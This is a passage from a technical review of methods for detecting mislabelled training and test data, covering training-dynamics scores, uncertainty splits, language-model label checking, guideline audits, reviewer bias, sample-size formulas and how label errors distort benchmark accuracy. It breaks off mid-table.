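Held-out predictions did not consistently improve the detection of wrong labels. For most methods other than confident learning, Pickler and colleagues recommend recording probabilities while the model trains on the full dataset, which also takes one training run instead of several. Checking labels with a model trained on those same labels is apparently less of a problem than it sounds if the analyst uses predictions made before the model has memorised them.

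Another signal is how stable the classifier's answer for an item is during training. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) describes earlier work that counted "forgetting events", in which a classifier gets an item right at one point in training and wrong later. These counts take time to build up. *LiLAW* (2025) compares scores for finding mislabelled pictures in CIFAR-100 after half the labels were replaced at random. It measures the chance that a score ranks a random mislabelled picture above a random correctly labelled one, so guessing gives 50%. After three epochs, forgetting counts reached 50% and the area under the margin reached 97%. After ten, they reached 58% and 96%.

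In the same comparison, some scores do well on this measure but badly on a second, the area under the precision–recall curve, probably because the second was computed with the ranking reversed. One of *LiLAW*'s own scores gets 0.97 on the first and 0.31 on the second, which can't both be right if half the labels are wrong. A perfectly reversed ranking would get $1 - \ln 2 \approx 0.31$ on the second measure, so a reversed ranking is a likelier explanation than the scores confusing mislabelled pictures with hard ones.

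Researchers also disagree about what instability means. *D2ACE* (2026) cites findings that predictions for wrongly labelled items flip during training, while hard items are misclassified steadily. It therefore multiplies an item's loss by one minus a running average of its flips, so that a steadily misclassified item counts as truly hard. The area under the margin gives the same item a very negative score, which marks it as probably mislabelled. *D2ACE*'s interpretation would be right for the antifreeze message but wrong for a mislabelled item if the network's predictions keep differing from its label until the end of training.

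Entropy has a similar weakness. It is high when the predicted probabilities are spread evenly over the classes. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) found that entropy fell steadily for correctly labelled medical images and stayed high for mislabelled ones. But it did not reliably separate mislabelled images from hard, correctly labelled ones, so the paper adds a second signal.

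A more promising way to separate the two is to continue training on different data. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* mentions a method that does this with a second part of the training set. The network learns the first part, then trains only on the second, while the analyst tracks which items from the first part it forgets. Many other messages about arson contradict the label on the shop message, so the network should forget that label quickly. Hardly anything contradicts the label on the antifreeze message, so the network should keep it longer, as in the last column of the table. Like held-out predictions, the method fails if annotators made the same mistake in both parts.

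### Testing the methods on different kinds of hard item

Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, pointed out that most of these methods had been tested only on random wrong labels, the easiest case. None of the 18 they surveyed had been evaluated quantitatively on rare but valid items. They ran 13 methods on eight types of hard item, in over 14,000 combinations of method, dataset, network and settings. Most of the work used the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, which have very few label errors of their own, so the researchers knew which items they had altered.

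The types fall into three groups:

| Group | How the researchers made the items |
|---|---|
| Mislabelled | Changed labels at random, by class, to a neighbouring number, or to a class that the particular item resembles (a 1 labelled as a 7) |
| Outlying | Added noise or changed the texture, or swapped in unrelated pictures, such as photographs among the digits |
| Atypical | Shifted the picture so that part was cut off, or magnified it to twice its size |

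Random label errors and unrelated pictures were much easier to find than plausible label errors and atypical pictures. Scores based on confidence over the course of training did best overall. Along with scores based on losses or distances, they also gave the most consistent rankings when the researchers repeated the training. Differences within a family of methods were mostly not statistically significant, so choosing between two confidence scores matters less than choosing the family. All the methods got worse as the share of altered items approached half.

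These results are limited evidence that a method can tell why an item is hard, because each main test altered items in only one way and checked whether the method could pick them out from the untouched ones. A method that gives high scores to both mislabelled and atypical items would do well on both tests, yet it couldn't help decide whether to relabel the antifreeze message or collect more like it. Seedat and colleagues say that such methods can't tell which type of hardness a dataset has. They include one example with two types at once and leave the rest to future work. The later benchmark by Pickler and colleagues covers only label errors, so it doesn't test whether methods can tell the types apart either.

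### Splitting the uncertainty

Another approach tries to measure scarcity and ambiguity separately. It divides a classifier's uncertainty about an item into a part due to the data, called *aleatoric*, and a part due to limited knowledge, called *epistemic*. More training data should reduce only the epistemic part.

To estimate them, an analyst trains several models on the same task, for instance from different random starting points. If $p_m$ is the prediction of model $m$, $\bar{p}$ is the average of all $M$ predictions and $H$ is entropy, then

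$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{knowledge}}.$$

The data part is high if each model is unsure. The knowledge part is high if the models are individually confident but contradict each other. With two models, the result might look like this:

| Message | "Threat", model 1 | "Threat", model 2 | Total (bits) | Data | Knowledge |
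|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You'll regret this" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Antifreeze, models disagree | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Antifreeze, models agree | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The first two rows match the theory. In the last row, both models trained on the same two threats against animals and made the same wrong prediction, so the knowledge part is zero even though scarce data caused the mistake. If both had predicted 0.6 because neither had learned anything useful, the antifreeze message would look the same as "You'll regret this". The formula measures disagreement between models, and models with the same data and a similar design often fail to learn the same things.

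Whole groups of models can fail on clear items. All 66 of Guo's classifiers misclassified some of the same correctly labelled, single-object pictures. The knowledge part would be small if most of the classifiers gave the same wrong answer and large if their answers were scattered.

The data part doesn't distinguish ambiguity from random label errors. In the two worlds with identical labels, a model should learn to answer "threat" with the same probability, 0.7, so the data part would also be the same.

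The terminology is also unsettled. Northcutt and colleagues first call label noise aleatoric and errors in the model's probabilities epistemic, but they swap the two terms after their main theorem.

### Large language models as checkers

A large language model that works from a written definition doesn't have to be trained on the doubtful labels, which removes the most direct form of circularity. But its original training data may have included the dataset, in which case the model might repeat some of the dataset's errors.

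Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, checked four datasets that record whether one text is factually consistent with another. They gave four language models four differently worded prompts each and averaged the resulting probabilities. The models' labels differed from the original labels on 17.5% to 39.4% of the 160 items sampled from each dataset. Two of the researchers then relabelled those items without seeing the original labels or the models' labels.

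| Dataset and task | Models disagree with the label | Label wrong | Share of disagreements that were label errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS, paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |
| VitaminC, fact checking | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| MNBM, summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN, dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |

Between 6% and 21% of the labels were wrong, and slightly under half of all disagreements between the models and the labels were the annotators' mistakes. That share rose to over two-thirds when the models gave their answer a probability above 95%. Up to a third of these confident flags were not human errors, so relabelling them all automatically would add new errors. Apart from mistakes in the relabelling, the 6% and 21% figures are minimums for the samples, because nobody rechecked the items on which the models agreed with the label.

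The two experts who did the relabelling agreed on only 76% of items at first, with a kappa of 0.49, and on 93% after discussing their differences. Some of the "label errors" may therefore be ambiguous items on which the experts agreed only after discussion. The models date from 2023 and 2024. Current ones would probably make fewer mistakes, but they couldn't remove that ambiguity.

When Nahum and colleagues flipped or removed the training labels that the models contradicted with high confidence, classifiers trained on the result improved by up to 4%. Doing the same to randomly chosen labels brought no such improvement. Flipping worked better than removal for the labels the models contradicted most confidently, perhaps because it kept all the examples.

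### Checking whether a label is reasonable

On a subjective task, a checker that flags every label it wouldn't have chosen will treat minority opinions as mistakes. Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Hallucinate Too*, instead call a label reasonable if a person who would have chosen another one can still accept some line of reasoning that leads to it. By this test, both labels for "You'll regret this" are reasonable, but "not a threat" is not a reasonable label for the shop message.

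The test gives a language model a prompt with several worked examples, one of which is the item being checked, along with its label. The model then classifies that same item. It usually copies the label from the prompt if the label is at all plausible to it. If it gives a different answer, the label is suspicious, and the model's answer is a suggested correction.

On a collection of tweets labelled with emotions, the more capable models reproduced the original labels far more often than random labels. On two other collections, most models accepted different annotators' labels at similar rates, although those annotators often disagreed. These models rejected the combined labels more often, which suggests that merging several people's answers can produce a set of emotions that none of them would consider reasonable. Smaller models tended to copy whatever labels they were given, so their agreement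 is not evidence that a label is reasonable.

Six colleagues of the researchers, all male students in their twenties, also judged some of the tweet labels. Their judgements matched those of GPT-4 and a version of GPT-4o much better than chance, but their agreement with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B was not statistically significant. Replacing the rejected labels in both the training and test sets barely raised a small classifier's F1 on the tweets, from 0.689 to 0.692, and replacing them in the training set alone lowered it to 0.680. These scores are little evidence that the corrections improved the labels, though the drop doesn't prove the corrections were bad, since the original test labels may contain the same errors.

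*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) automates the procedure behind VariErr, in which annotators explained their labels and later judged the explanations. A language model writes explanations for every possible label of an item, then scores from 0 to 1 how well each explanation supports its label. If all the explanations for a label score below a threshold, the label counts as an error.

The models justified almost all three possible labels for each of the 500 items, while the human annotators had justified an average of 1.76. A model's explanation for a label is therefore not evidence that the label is defensible, and identifying wrong labels depends entirely on the scoring.

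Zuo and colleagues tested the scores against the errors that VariErr's annotators had admitted to. They measured average precision, which is higher when real errors are ranked near the top. A random ranking gets 14.7, and one based on a classifier's training history gets 22.8. Only one of the twelve combinations of model and prompt beat the training history, with 26.8. In that setting, Llama 3.3 70B scored each explanation alongside those of three other models. Of the 100 labels it ranked most suspicious, 31 were admitted errors. The smaller models did about as well as chance.

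Zuo and colleagues also removed the flagged labels and trained classifiers to predict how 100 other people had labelled similar items. Removing the labels that language models flagged raised F1 compared with keeping every label, while removing the errors that people had admitted lowered it. Zuo and colleagues see this as evidence for the language models. But removing the labels flagged by the models usually moved the predicted distribution of labels further from the human one. The test may also penalise correct removals, because many of the 100 people might still choose a label that its own annotator has withdrawn.

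## Human review of errors and category definitions

Most automatic methods compare labels, predictions and distances but don't use the written definitions of the categories, so a flaw in the guidelines can look like another cause of error. For example, if the definition of "threat" doesn't cover legal action, annotators have to guess how to label "I'll see you in court". If their guesses vary, the message's neighbours will have mixed labels, which looks like ambiguity, and confident learning may report label errors. If the annotators agreed on a rule but never wrote it down, their labels will look consistent, and disagreements with a language model that has only the written definition will look like model error.

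Unwritten rules can greatly affect how often coders agree. Tai and Li cite a project on how politicians claim credit for European summits. Its trained coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, but independent coders who had only the published definitions reached about 0.43.

Gaps in definitions may also stay hidden until people start labelling. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes a new annotation of ImageNet's validation images by seven trained annotators. The team expected to be able to write reliable guidelines in advance using earlier studies of the dataset, but had to keep revising them as questions arose, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun or a face in a mirror counts as a face. The original instruction to label every visible object also failed, because the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked.

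In *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant*, Matveyenko, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute their tool's coding errors mainly to under-specified categories and missing context. Their best combination of models agreed with human coders at a kappa of 0.61 overall and 0.71 on the 11 categories with clear definitions. The definitions may not explain the whole difference, since those categories may also be easier to code for other reasons.

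### Tai and Li's audit

Tai and Li use a language model's errors to find guideline defects. The model gets the written definitions and no training on the labels, so it can't learn the coders' unwritten rules from examples. The audit has five steps:

1. On a development set, compute each class's precision (how often the model is right when it predicts the class), recall and F1. Select the class with the lowest F1 if it is clearly below the next lowest. Also select the class with the largest gap between precision and recall if chance is unlikely to explain the gap.
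2. Find the classes that the model confuses with the selected ones.
3. For each common confusion, read five affected documents, or up to ten if the cause is unclear, and assign a cause.
4. Revise a definition only if the same faulty clause explains most of the documents read. If several definitions need work, change one at a time.
5. Test every version on held-out documents, without using the results to choose or reword the revisions.

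In step 3, the reviewer compares the document with the written rules and chooses one of four causes:

| What the reviewer finds | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The rules clearly support the reference label | Model error | Leave the definitions alone |
| The rules clearly support the prediction, or similar documents have conflicting labels | Reference-label problem | Report it, and leave the definitions alone |
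| The rules are incomplete, vague or contradictory, but a clarification would settle the case | Guideline defect | Revise the definition |
| Only a new criterion would settle the case | Substantive question | Ask an expert in the subject |

The last two rows can be hard to tell apart. For example, a project might add a sentence to its threat guidelines saying that threatening a lawsuit doesn't count. If the guidelines already require physical harm, the new sentence only makes that explicit. If they don't specify what kind of harm matters, it changes what the project measures.

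The scheme has no separate category for intrinsic ambiguity, so a reviewer would have to record an ambiguous text such as "You'll regret this" as a reference-label problem or as unresolved.

Tai and Li first applied the audit to news reports of political violence in Pakistan, which an earlier project had sorted into twelve event types. On the 573 development reports, Llama-3.3-70B had its lowest F1 on "Other", at 0.404, and its next lowest was 0.597. Of the 50 reports labelled "Other", the model classified 21 correctly and 15 as assassinations.

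The reviewers found defects in two definitions. The definition of "Other" mostly described what the class excluded. The definition of "Assassination" required deliberate targeting, but a note extended the label to bodies found with bullet wounds or signs of torture. An unexplained killing therefore fitted both classes.

The revised "Other" category covers reports with too little information about the attacker and the target, and events that fit no other category, such as injuries from unexploded ordnance. Under the revised note, a body with signs of violence counts as an assassination only if the report indicates that someone singled out the victim.

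On 1,045 held-out reports, F1 for "Other" rose from 0.429 to 0.535, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.031 to 0.185. F1 for "Riot" rose from 0.725 to 0.771 although nobody had edited its definition, probably because the model mislabeled fewer riots as "Other" under the new definition of "Other". The average F1 over all twelve classes rose only from 0.731 to 0.734. Some classes got worse, and the model's recall on government attacks on civilians fell from 33% to 26%.

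Tai and Li also replaced the class names with codes such as "L001". With the original definitions, this lowered F1 for "Other" on the development set from 0.404 to 0.235. The model had apparently been using the everyday meaning of "other" to fill in what the definition left out. With the revised definitions and the names still hidden, F1 was 0.416.

### The militant hideouts

The audit also selected "government attack on civilians", because the model found only 46% of these reports in the development set. Here Tai and Li attributed the misses to the labels. They list six short reports of security forces attacking the hideouts or houses of suspected militants or outlaws, none of which mentions a casualty or a two-sided fight. Three are labeled "attack on civilians" and three "attack on non-state combatants", but the model chose "combatants" for all six. Tai and Li left the definition unchanged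 because rewriting it to match such labels would have been pointless.

The labels may be less arbitrary than they look. In all three reports labelled "combatants", the forces used helicopters or jets. In the three labelled "civilians", police or security forces destroyed the buildings, with no mention of aircraft. A seventh report, flagged in an earlier error analysis, fits the same pattern. It is labelled "civilians", and the forces destroyed eight houses with tanks and artillery present. Perhaps the coders treated air strikes as combat and demolitions as attacks on property.

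Seven selected reports can't establish that the coders followed an unwritten rule, but another result also suggests that the labels follow a pattern. A smaller model trained on this project's labels reached an F1 of 0.805 on the class, compared with 0.597 for the untrained Llama model, and it could not have learned purely random labels. If the coders did follow an unwritten rule, the cause is a defect in the guidelines after all, and the original coders could confirm it.

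### A revision that helped one model and hurt another

Tai and Li's other case was the project on European summits, which sorts politicians' statements into credit-claiming, credit-sharing, blame-shifting and "Descriptive" (giving nobody credit or blame). Llama predicted "Descriptive" for 70 statements in the development set, 29 of which had another label.

The definitions contradicted each other. In one passage, a statement that Europe "must" or "should" do something counted as descriptive, while another allowed credit for future actions. Under the revised definitions, such a statement is descriptive only if it credits no specific actor. On held-out statements, F1 for credit-sharing rose from 0.589 to 0.653. F1 for "descriptive" fell slightly, from 0.623 to 0.605, because the model used the label less often and missed more descriptive statements.

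When Tai and Li repeated the audit with another model, Gemma-4-31B, the audit selected credit-sharing instead. Gemma tended to read "we and our partners achieved this" as a politician claiming credit alone. After a new clause specified that joint credit counts as sharing, Gemma's held-out F1 for credit-sharing rose by 0.044. The same clause lowered Llama's F1 by 0.029 for credit-sharing and 0.054 for credit-claiming. Llama hadn't had Gemma's problem, and it applied the clause too broadly.

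The clause had appeared to help Llama slightly on the development set, so the harm would have gone unnoticed without held-out statements. The "Other" and "Assassination" revisions transferred better, raising Gemma's held-out F1 by 0.052 for "Other" and 0.080 for "Riot".

The two models also made many of the same mistakes. Llama labelled nine assassinations as "Other", and Gemma did the same for eight of them. This suggests a problem with the definitions or the labels, but models trained on similar text can also misinterpret the same cases in the same way.

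### Why better agreement doesn't make a rule right

A higher F1 on held-out data means the model reproduces the existing labels better under the new wording. The held-out labels came from the same coding project as the development labels, so a rule that copies the coders' mistakes would also score well. Suppose every annotator labels "I'll see you in court" as "not a threat". Adding "legal action doesn't count" to the definition would raise agreement, but the rule could still be wrong if the project exists to protect witnesses from intimidation.

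Rules derived from labels can be strange. Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, had a language model write rules for product categories that a classifier confused. One rule puts a tablet case under "Mobiles & Accessories" if the listing names a tablet brand or has features such as a flip cover, and under "Computers" if it stresses materials such as leather. Together the rules improved accuracy on the catalogue, but few people would choose to divide tablet cases this way, and the rule probably describes how sellers happened to file them.

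Tai and Li suggest having people independently apply the old and new definitions. If they agree with each other more often under the new definition, it is easier to apply consistently. Experts in the subject still have to judge whether it captures what the project wants to measure.

### Shares found in other reviews

de Andrade, Cunha and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Hardest Errors of Contextual Embedding Based Classifiers*, studied reviews labelled positive or negative. From each of three datasets, they sampled 60 texts that all five of their classifiers got wrong. Four people read each text and decided whether the model or the human had misclassified it. They blamed the model for 50% of the Amazon product reviews, 65% of one set of film reviews and almost 80% of the other. They blamed the human label for 33%, 16.7% and 6.7%.

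"Model" is a broad category here. It includes texts that praise and criticise a product about equally, which this report calls ambiguous, and sarcastic texts, which are model errors if readers clearly recognise the sarcasm. Reviewers said that the model had missed clear cues other than sarcasm in only 25%, 26.7% and 36.7% of the texts.

The share of wrong labels is uncertain too. Of the 20 Amazon reviews for which reviewers blamed the human, they gave "incorrect label" as the reason for only 13 (65%). The labels came from customers' star ratings, not hand annotation, with one or two stars counted as negative and four or five as positive. A customer may complain about a rope and still give it four stars because the seller refunded the money. That rating would accurately record the customer's opinion, but the review's text wouldn't support it.

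Gupta and colleagues categorised all 737 errors that their best system made on 3,880 listings from the Indian shop Flipkart. They attributed 20.8% to inconsistent categories, 31.2% to overlapping ones and 9.9% to a search step that left out the right category. The remaining 38.1% were labelled "long-tail / other". The inconsistent categories are guideline defects. The catalogue has both "Car Interior & Exterior" and "Car Interior", under different parent categories, and this pair accounts for 114 of the 153 errors in that group. "Fusion Wear" overlaps with other clothing by design, since it blends Western and Indian styles. The breakdown has no category for wrong labels, so any errors they caused are counted in the other groups.

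*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reviews all 676 apparent mistakes that one large model made on 20,000 ImageNet images. Experts had previously given many of these images several acceptable labels. A panel of five found that in 298 cases (44%) the prediction was correct or unclear, or the original label was faulty. The other 378 were real mistakes, and the panel considered about 40% of those obvious to anyone who understood the categories. In a sample of 100 errors from a newer image set, ImageNetV2, the panel found that 47 were not real mistakes.

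The table puts these results beside those of Guo, whose 66 classifiers all failed on the same ImageNet images.

| Review | Errors examined | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| de Andrade and colleagues, Amazon | 60 texts that five classifiers got wrong | 50% model, 33% human label, 17% undecided |
| de Andrade and colleagues, films | 60 such texts from each of two datasets | 65% and almost 80% model, 16.7% and 6.7% human label |
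| Gupta and colleagues | All 737 errors of one system | 52% inconsistent or overlapping categories, no category for wrong labels |
| Vasudevan and colleagues | All 676 apparent errors of one model | 56% real mistakes, 44% correct, unclear or badly labelled |
| Guo | 1,833 images that 66 classifiers got wrong | 61% wrong label, 26% correct label but several objects |

The table does not rank datasets by label quality, because the studies used different categories and chose their errors in different ways. Guo's 66 networks differ in design, so at least one is likely to classify a clear, correctly labelled image correctly, which keeps that image out of the errors reviewed. All five classifiers in the sentiment study used representations from the same language model, BERT, so they would tend to fail together if those representations did not capture the sarcasm. Vasudevan and colleagues started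 from labels that experts had already improved, which removed many easy label errors before counting.

The shares also depend on how good the classifier is. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 invented messages have wrong labels, and a classifier answers all 30 correctly but gets 70 others wrong. Label errors then explain 30% of its 100 disagreements with the labels. With the same labels, a better classifier that gets only 10 others wrong has 40 disagreements, and label errors explain 75% of them.

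### Reviewers who see the model's answer

De Andrade and colleagues used a form that showed reviewers both labels, identified which came from a person and which from the model, and asked "Who misclassified the text?" Reviewers who expect models to fail on sarcasm may blame the model too readily, while those who trust models may be too quick to blame the person. The question also implies that somebody was wrong, and reviewers could answer "I don't know" but not "both answers are reasonable".

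Hiding the source of a suggested label only partly prevents it from biasing reviewers. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to reconsider images on which GPT-4o disagreed with their new labels. The annotators saw the competing answers without knowing where each came from. In about half of the disputed single-label cases, they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own. Some of these changes must be real corrections, but a plausible suggestion can also persuade people to see something they otherwise wouldn't. The study can't separate the two effects because no comparison group reconsidered the images without suggestions.

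Reviewers who work without suggestions tend instead to overlook things. In the panel of Vasudevan and colleagues, sometimes only one member noticed the evidence that changed the outcome. The panel accepted one prediction of "taxi" only after identifying the city from a bridge in the background and looking up what its taxis look like. Guo had one annotator label images without seeing their existing labels. The images came from ImageNet-Hard, a collection that a strong classifier had failed on. For those from sources other than ImageNet, this gave a wrong-label rate of 41%, or 57% after correcting for errors the annotator had probably missed.

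A sensible compromise is to have reviewers label each item before they see any other answer, then show them the reference label and the prediction in random order and record any change. An analyst can also plant wrong suggestions among the real ones. If reviewers accept 10% of the planted answers, some of their other "corrections" are probably due to suggestion too. Adding some of the 900 messages on which the classifier and annotators agree would keep reviewers from assuming every item contains a mistake.

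### How far reviewers agree

De Andrade and colleagues report that reviewers reached consensus on who was wrong for at least 86.7% of the texts in each dataset. But they counted two votes out of four as a consensus if the other two votes went to different answers. Four people choosing at random among three answers would reach such a consensus 78% of the time:

$$\frac{3 + 24 + 36}{81} \approx 0.78.$$

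Of the 81 possible sets of votes, 3 are unanimous, 24 split three to one, and 36 split two to one to one. Unanimity is better evidence of agreement than a split vote because it is less likely to occur by chance. All four reviewers agreed on 33 of the 60 Amazon texts, or 55%, compared with the 4% expected by chance. At least one reviewer disagreed on the other 27.

Such differences persist even in careful, large-scale work. Guo compares two human relabellings of ImageNet's validation images. Reviewers judged 11.1% of the original labels wrong in one and 15.7% in the other, and the two sets of verdicts agree for 86% of images. Because reviewers accepted most labels both times, unrelated verdicts with these rates would agree about 77% of the time, so kappa is only about 0.4. These figures also imply that reviewers rejected the original label in both relabellings for only about 6% of images.

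A second review by the same kind of panel can also change many verdicts. Vasudevan and colleagues had 536 mistakes left after their first round, then excused another 158 after a more detailed review. Stopping after the first round would have overstated the number of real mistakes by 42%.

### How many errors to review

Suppose reviewers read $n$ randomly chosen errors and find that a share $\hat{p}$ have wrong labels. The Wilson interval, a standard 95% confidence interval that works reasonably well for small samples, is

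$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

For the Amazon reviews, $n = 60$ and $\hat{p} = 20/60$. The numerator is $0.365 \pm 0.124$ and the denominator is 1.064, so the interval runs from 23% to 46%. For the film reviews, with 4 wrong labels out of 60, it runs from 3% to 16%. Sixty texts are enough to show that the two datasets differ, but not to determine whether a quarter or nearly half of the Amazon errors come from the labels. The interval accounts only for random variation in which texts were sampled. If the reviewers are biased, reading more texts will narrow the interval but won't remove the bias.

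To estimate a share to within $w$ either way, the analyst needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{z^2\, p(1-p)}{w^2}$$

errors from a large pool. If the true share is about a third, that is 85 errors for 10 percentage points and 341 for 5 points. When the pool is small, fewer are enough. To describe only the 100 invented disagreements, reviewers would need to read about 47 of them for 10 points and 78 for 5 points, so they might as well read all 100. If the aim is to predict what share of the classifier's future errors will come from wrong labels, the 100 are themselves only a sample, and the interval would still be about 9 points either way.

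Looking for a faulty definition takes fewer documents than estimating a share of errors, but five is still a small number. Suppose a reviewer reads five randomly chosen documents from a confusion and blames a clause if at least three show the problem. If the clause causes 60% of the errors in that confusion, the reviewer has a 68% chance of catching it and would miss it about one time in three. The reviewer would also blame a clause that causes only 30% of the errors 16% of the time.

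Testing a revision takes more data. Tai and Li calculate that a test will probably detect an improvement if the new wording corrects about eight documents in a class and introduces no new errors. If the targeted error affects a share $p$ of the class, the held-out set therefore needs about $8/p$ documents from that class, or 100 for an error that affects 8% of them. The estimate applies only to recall, and a revision that also causes new errors would need a larger set.

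## How wrong labels distort measured accuracy

Wrong labels in a test set raise the error count when a correct prediction is marked as an error, and lower it when a wrong prediction matches the wrong label. Reviewers who read only the items counted as errors will find the first kind of mislabelled item and miss the second.

### The two-category formula

The formula that showed how wrong test labels raise the plateau of a learning curve applies to any test score. Let $e$ be the classifier's true error rate and $\rho$ the share of wrong labels. With two categories, the prediction and the label differ when exactly one of them is wrong. If the classifier and the annotators make their mistakes independently, the observed disagreement is therefore

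$$d = e(1-\rho) + (1-e)\rho.$$

For 1,000 invented messages with $e = 5\%$ and $\rho = 10\%$, the expected counts are:

| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction right** | 855, counted as correct | 95, counted as errors |
| **Prediction wrong** | 45, counted as errors | 5, counted as correct |

The measured error rate is 14%, almost three times the true one, and 9.5 of those 14 points are right predictions.

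An analyst who knows $\rho$ can solve for the true error rate, $e = (d-\rho)/(1-2\rho)$. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, used the same two assumptions, a known mislabelling rate and independence, to calculate how many noisy test labels are worth one perfect label. They found the number surprisingly low for realistic error rates. In the example above, comparing the variances of the two estimates gives about four noisy labels per perfect label.

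The independence assumption matters a great deal. If $h$ is the share of items on which the classifier and the label are both wrong, then without any assumption

$$d = e + \rho - 2h, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e = d - \rho + 2h.$$

If a classifier has a measured error rate of 10% and 5% of the labels are wrong, its true error rate could be well below or above 10%. It is 5.6% if the classifier's mistakes are independent of the label errors, 10% if it repeats half of the wrong labels, and 15% if it repeats all of them. To correct the score, an analyst needs to know both how many labels are wrong and how often the classifier repeats them.

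### Right predictions counted as errors

Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Label Errors in the Tobacco3482 Dataset*, reread all 3,482 scanned pages of a ten-category benchmark drawn from the internal documents of US tobacco companies. They found 258 pages with a wrong label, 151 that fitted no category, and 583 with several valid labels. A network called DiT disagreed with the original labels on 554 pages, which gave it an accuracy of 84.1%. On 147 of those pages DiT's label was valid, and another 49 fitted no category. So 196 of the 554 apparent mistakes (35%) were not real mistakes, and counting them as correct raises the accuracy to 89.7%.

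This recount only raises the score, because it still counts DiT as correct on the other 102 pages that fit no category, where it matched the label. Leaving out all 151 such pages gives an accuracy of 89.3%. The 258 wrong labels are a bigger problem, because DiT may have reproduced some of them, and Lim and colleagues don't report how many. Its accuracy would still be 89.3% if it reproduced none of them, but 81.5%, below its original score, if it reproduced them all.

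Neither extreme is likely, but we have reason to expect a fair number of hidden errors. About a quarter of the documents labeled as letters in Tobacco3482 have the wrong label, and most of these are really memos. RVL-CDIP, a larger collection from the same archive, contains thousands of examples of the same mistake, and DiT had already trained on it.

### A score better than the labels allow

LayoutLLM, the best published system on RVL-CDIP, has a reported error rate of 1.2%, far below the collection's label error rate. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, seven student volunteers inspected all 400,000 pages over about two years. They judged that 5.17% fit none of the 16 categories, 3.84% belong in a different one, and 1.49% fit several, which adds up to the 10.5% reported earlier. The 40,000 test pages have a similar rate, with 4,317 label errors (10.8%) and another 402 pages on which the reviewers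 couldn't decide.

Independent errors can't produce that result. Under independence, even a perfect classifier disagrees with every wrong label, so its measured error can't be lower than $\rho$. A cautious count excludes the 640 test pages that fit several categories, since a good classifier could match those labels. That leaves 3,677 wrong labels (9.2%), for which the correction formula gives LayoutLLM a true error rate of about −10%. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* (2026), an evaluation of software that looks for strokes in head scans, checks for impossible results of this kind. When it corrects its accuracy table for errors in the reference diagnosis, it discards any assumed error rates that produce negative counts.

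LayoutLLM's predictions differ from at most 480 test labels. Even if all 480 were wrong, it would have reproduced the other 3,197 wrong labels, or 87% of the total. Nobody can check this directly because its developers have not released the trained classifier. But the auditors tested LayoutLMv3, a network that uses the text, layout and image of a page. On the 1,166 test pages that the auditors moved to another category, it gave the original label 75.8% of the time and the corrected one only 15.7%. A much simpler classifier that only weighs words gave the original label 56.8% of the time and the corrected one 34.6%.

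Classifiers don't always learn the mistakes in their labels. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) reports that the best spam filters make fewer errors than the user feedback they were trained on contains. When users misfile an email occasionally, their mistakes form no pattern for a filter to learn. The audit's remark that a model can't be correct more often than its labels is therefore too strong as a general rule.

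### How models learn to reproduce wrong labels

One explanation is that the mistakes in RVL-CDIP follow patterns. Of the 2,129 invoices that the auditors relabelled, 1,846 became budgets, and of 597 scientific publications, 548 became news articles. A model that sees thousands of such examples in training learns where the original labellers drew the line. (For the same reason, confident learning found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels in the test set.)

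Some of these patterns may be conventions rather than mistakes. RVL-CDIP came without category definitions, so the auditors wrote their own. For instance, they assigned cheques to "budget" because cheques were more common there than among the invoices. Another team could have chosen definitions under which fewer labels were wrong. Other cases are errors under any convention. Hundreds of pages contain only a notice that the image is not available online, and most are labeled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that the auditors trained on the original labels classified all 54 such pages in the test set as advertisements.

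Near-duplicates are a second possible explanation. The audit found that 35.2% of the test pages have a near-copy in the training set, either another scan of the same page or the same form with different entries. If the copy has the same wrong label, a model can memorize that label. But only 28.1% of pages with a wrong or doubtful label have a detected copy, compared with 36.1% of correctly labelled pages.

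LayoutLMv3's published accuracy is 94.8% on all test labels and 97.2% on those the auditors accepted, so it must match about 77% of the labels they rejected or doubted. The same rough calculation gives 72% for pages without a detected copy and about 90% for pages with one. Copies therefore seem to help the model reproduce these labels, but it reproduces most of them without that help. The copy detector misses about one pair in six, too few to change this conclusion.

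A third explanation is the identification number that lawyers stamped on nearly every page. Pages with neighbouring numbers often have the same label, and a classifier given only the stamps is right 69% of the time. When the auditors erased the stamps from the test pages, image classifiers lost 11.6 to 18.3 points of accuracy on pages that fit no category, fit several or were doubtful, and only 2.2 to 3.6 points on the rest. The stamps apparently helped most on pages whose other content gave little evidence for their label.

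### What retraining changed

The auditors repaired the labels, the duplicates and the stamps both separately and together. For LayoutLMv3 the results were:

| Repair | Test pages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40,000 | 94.8% |
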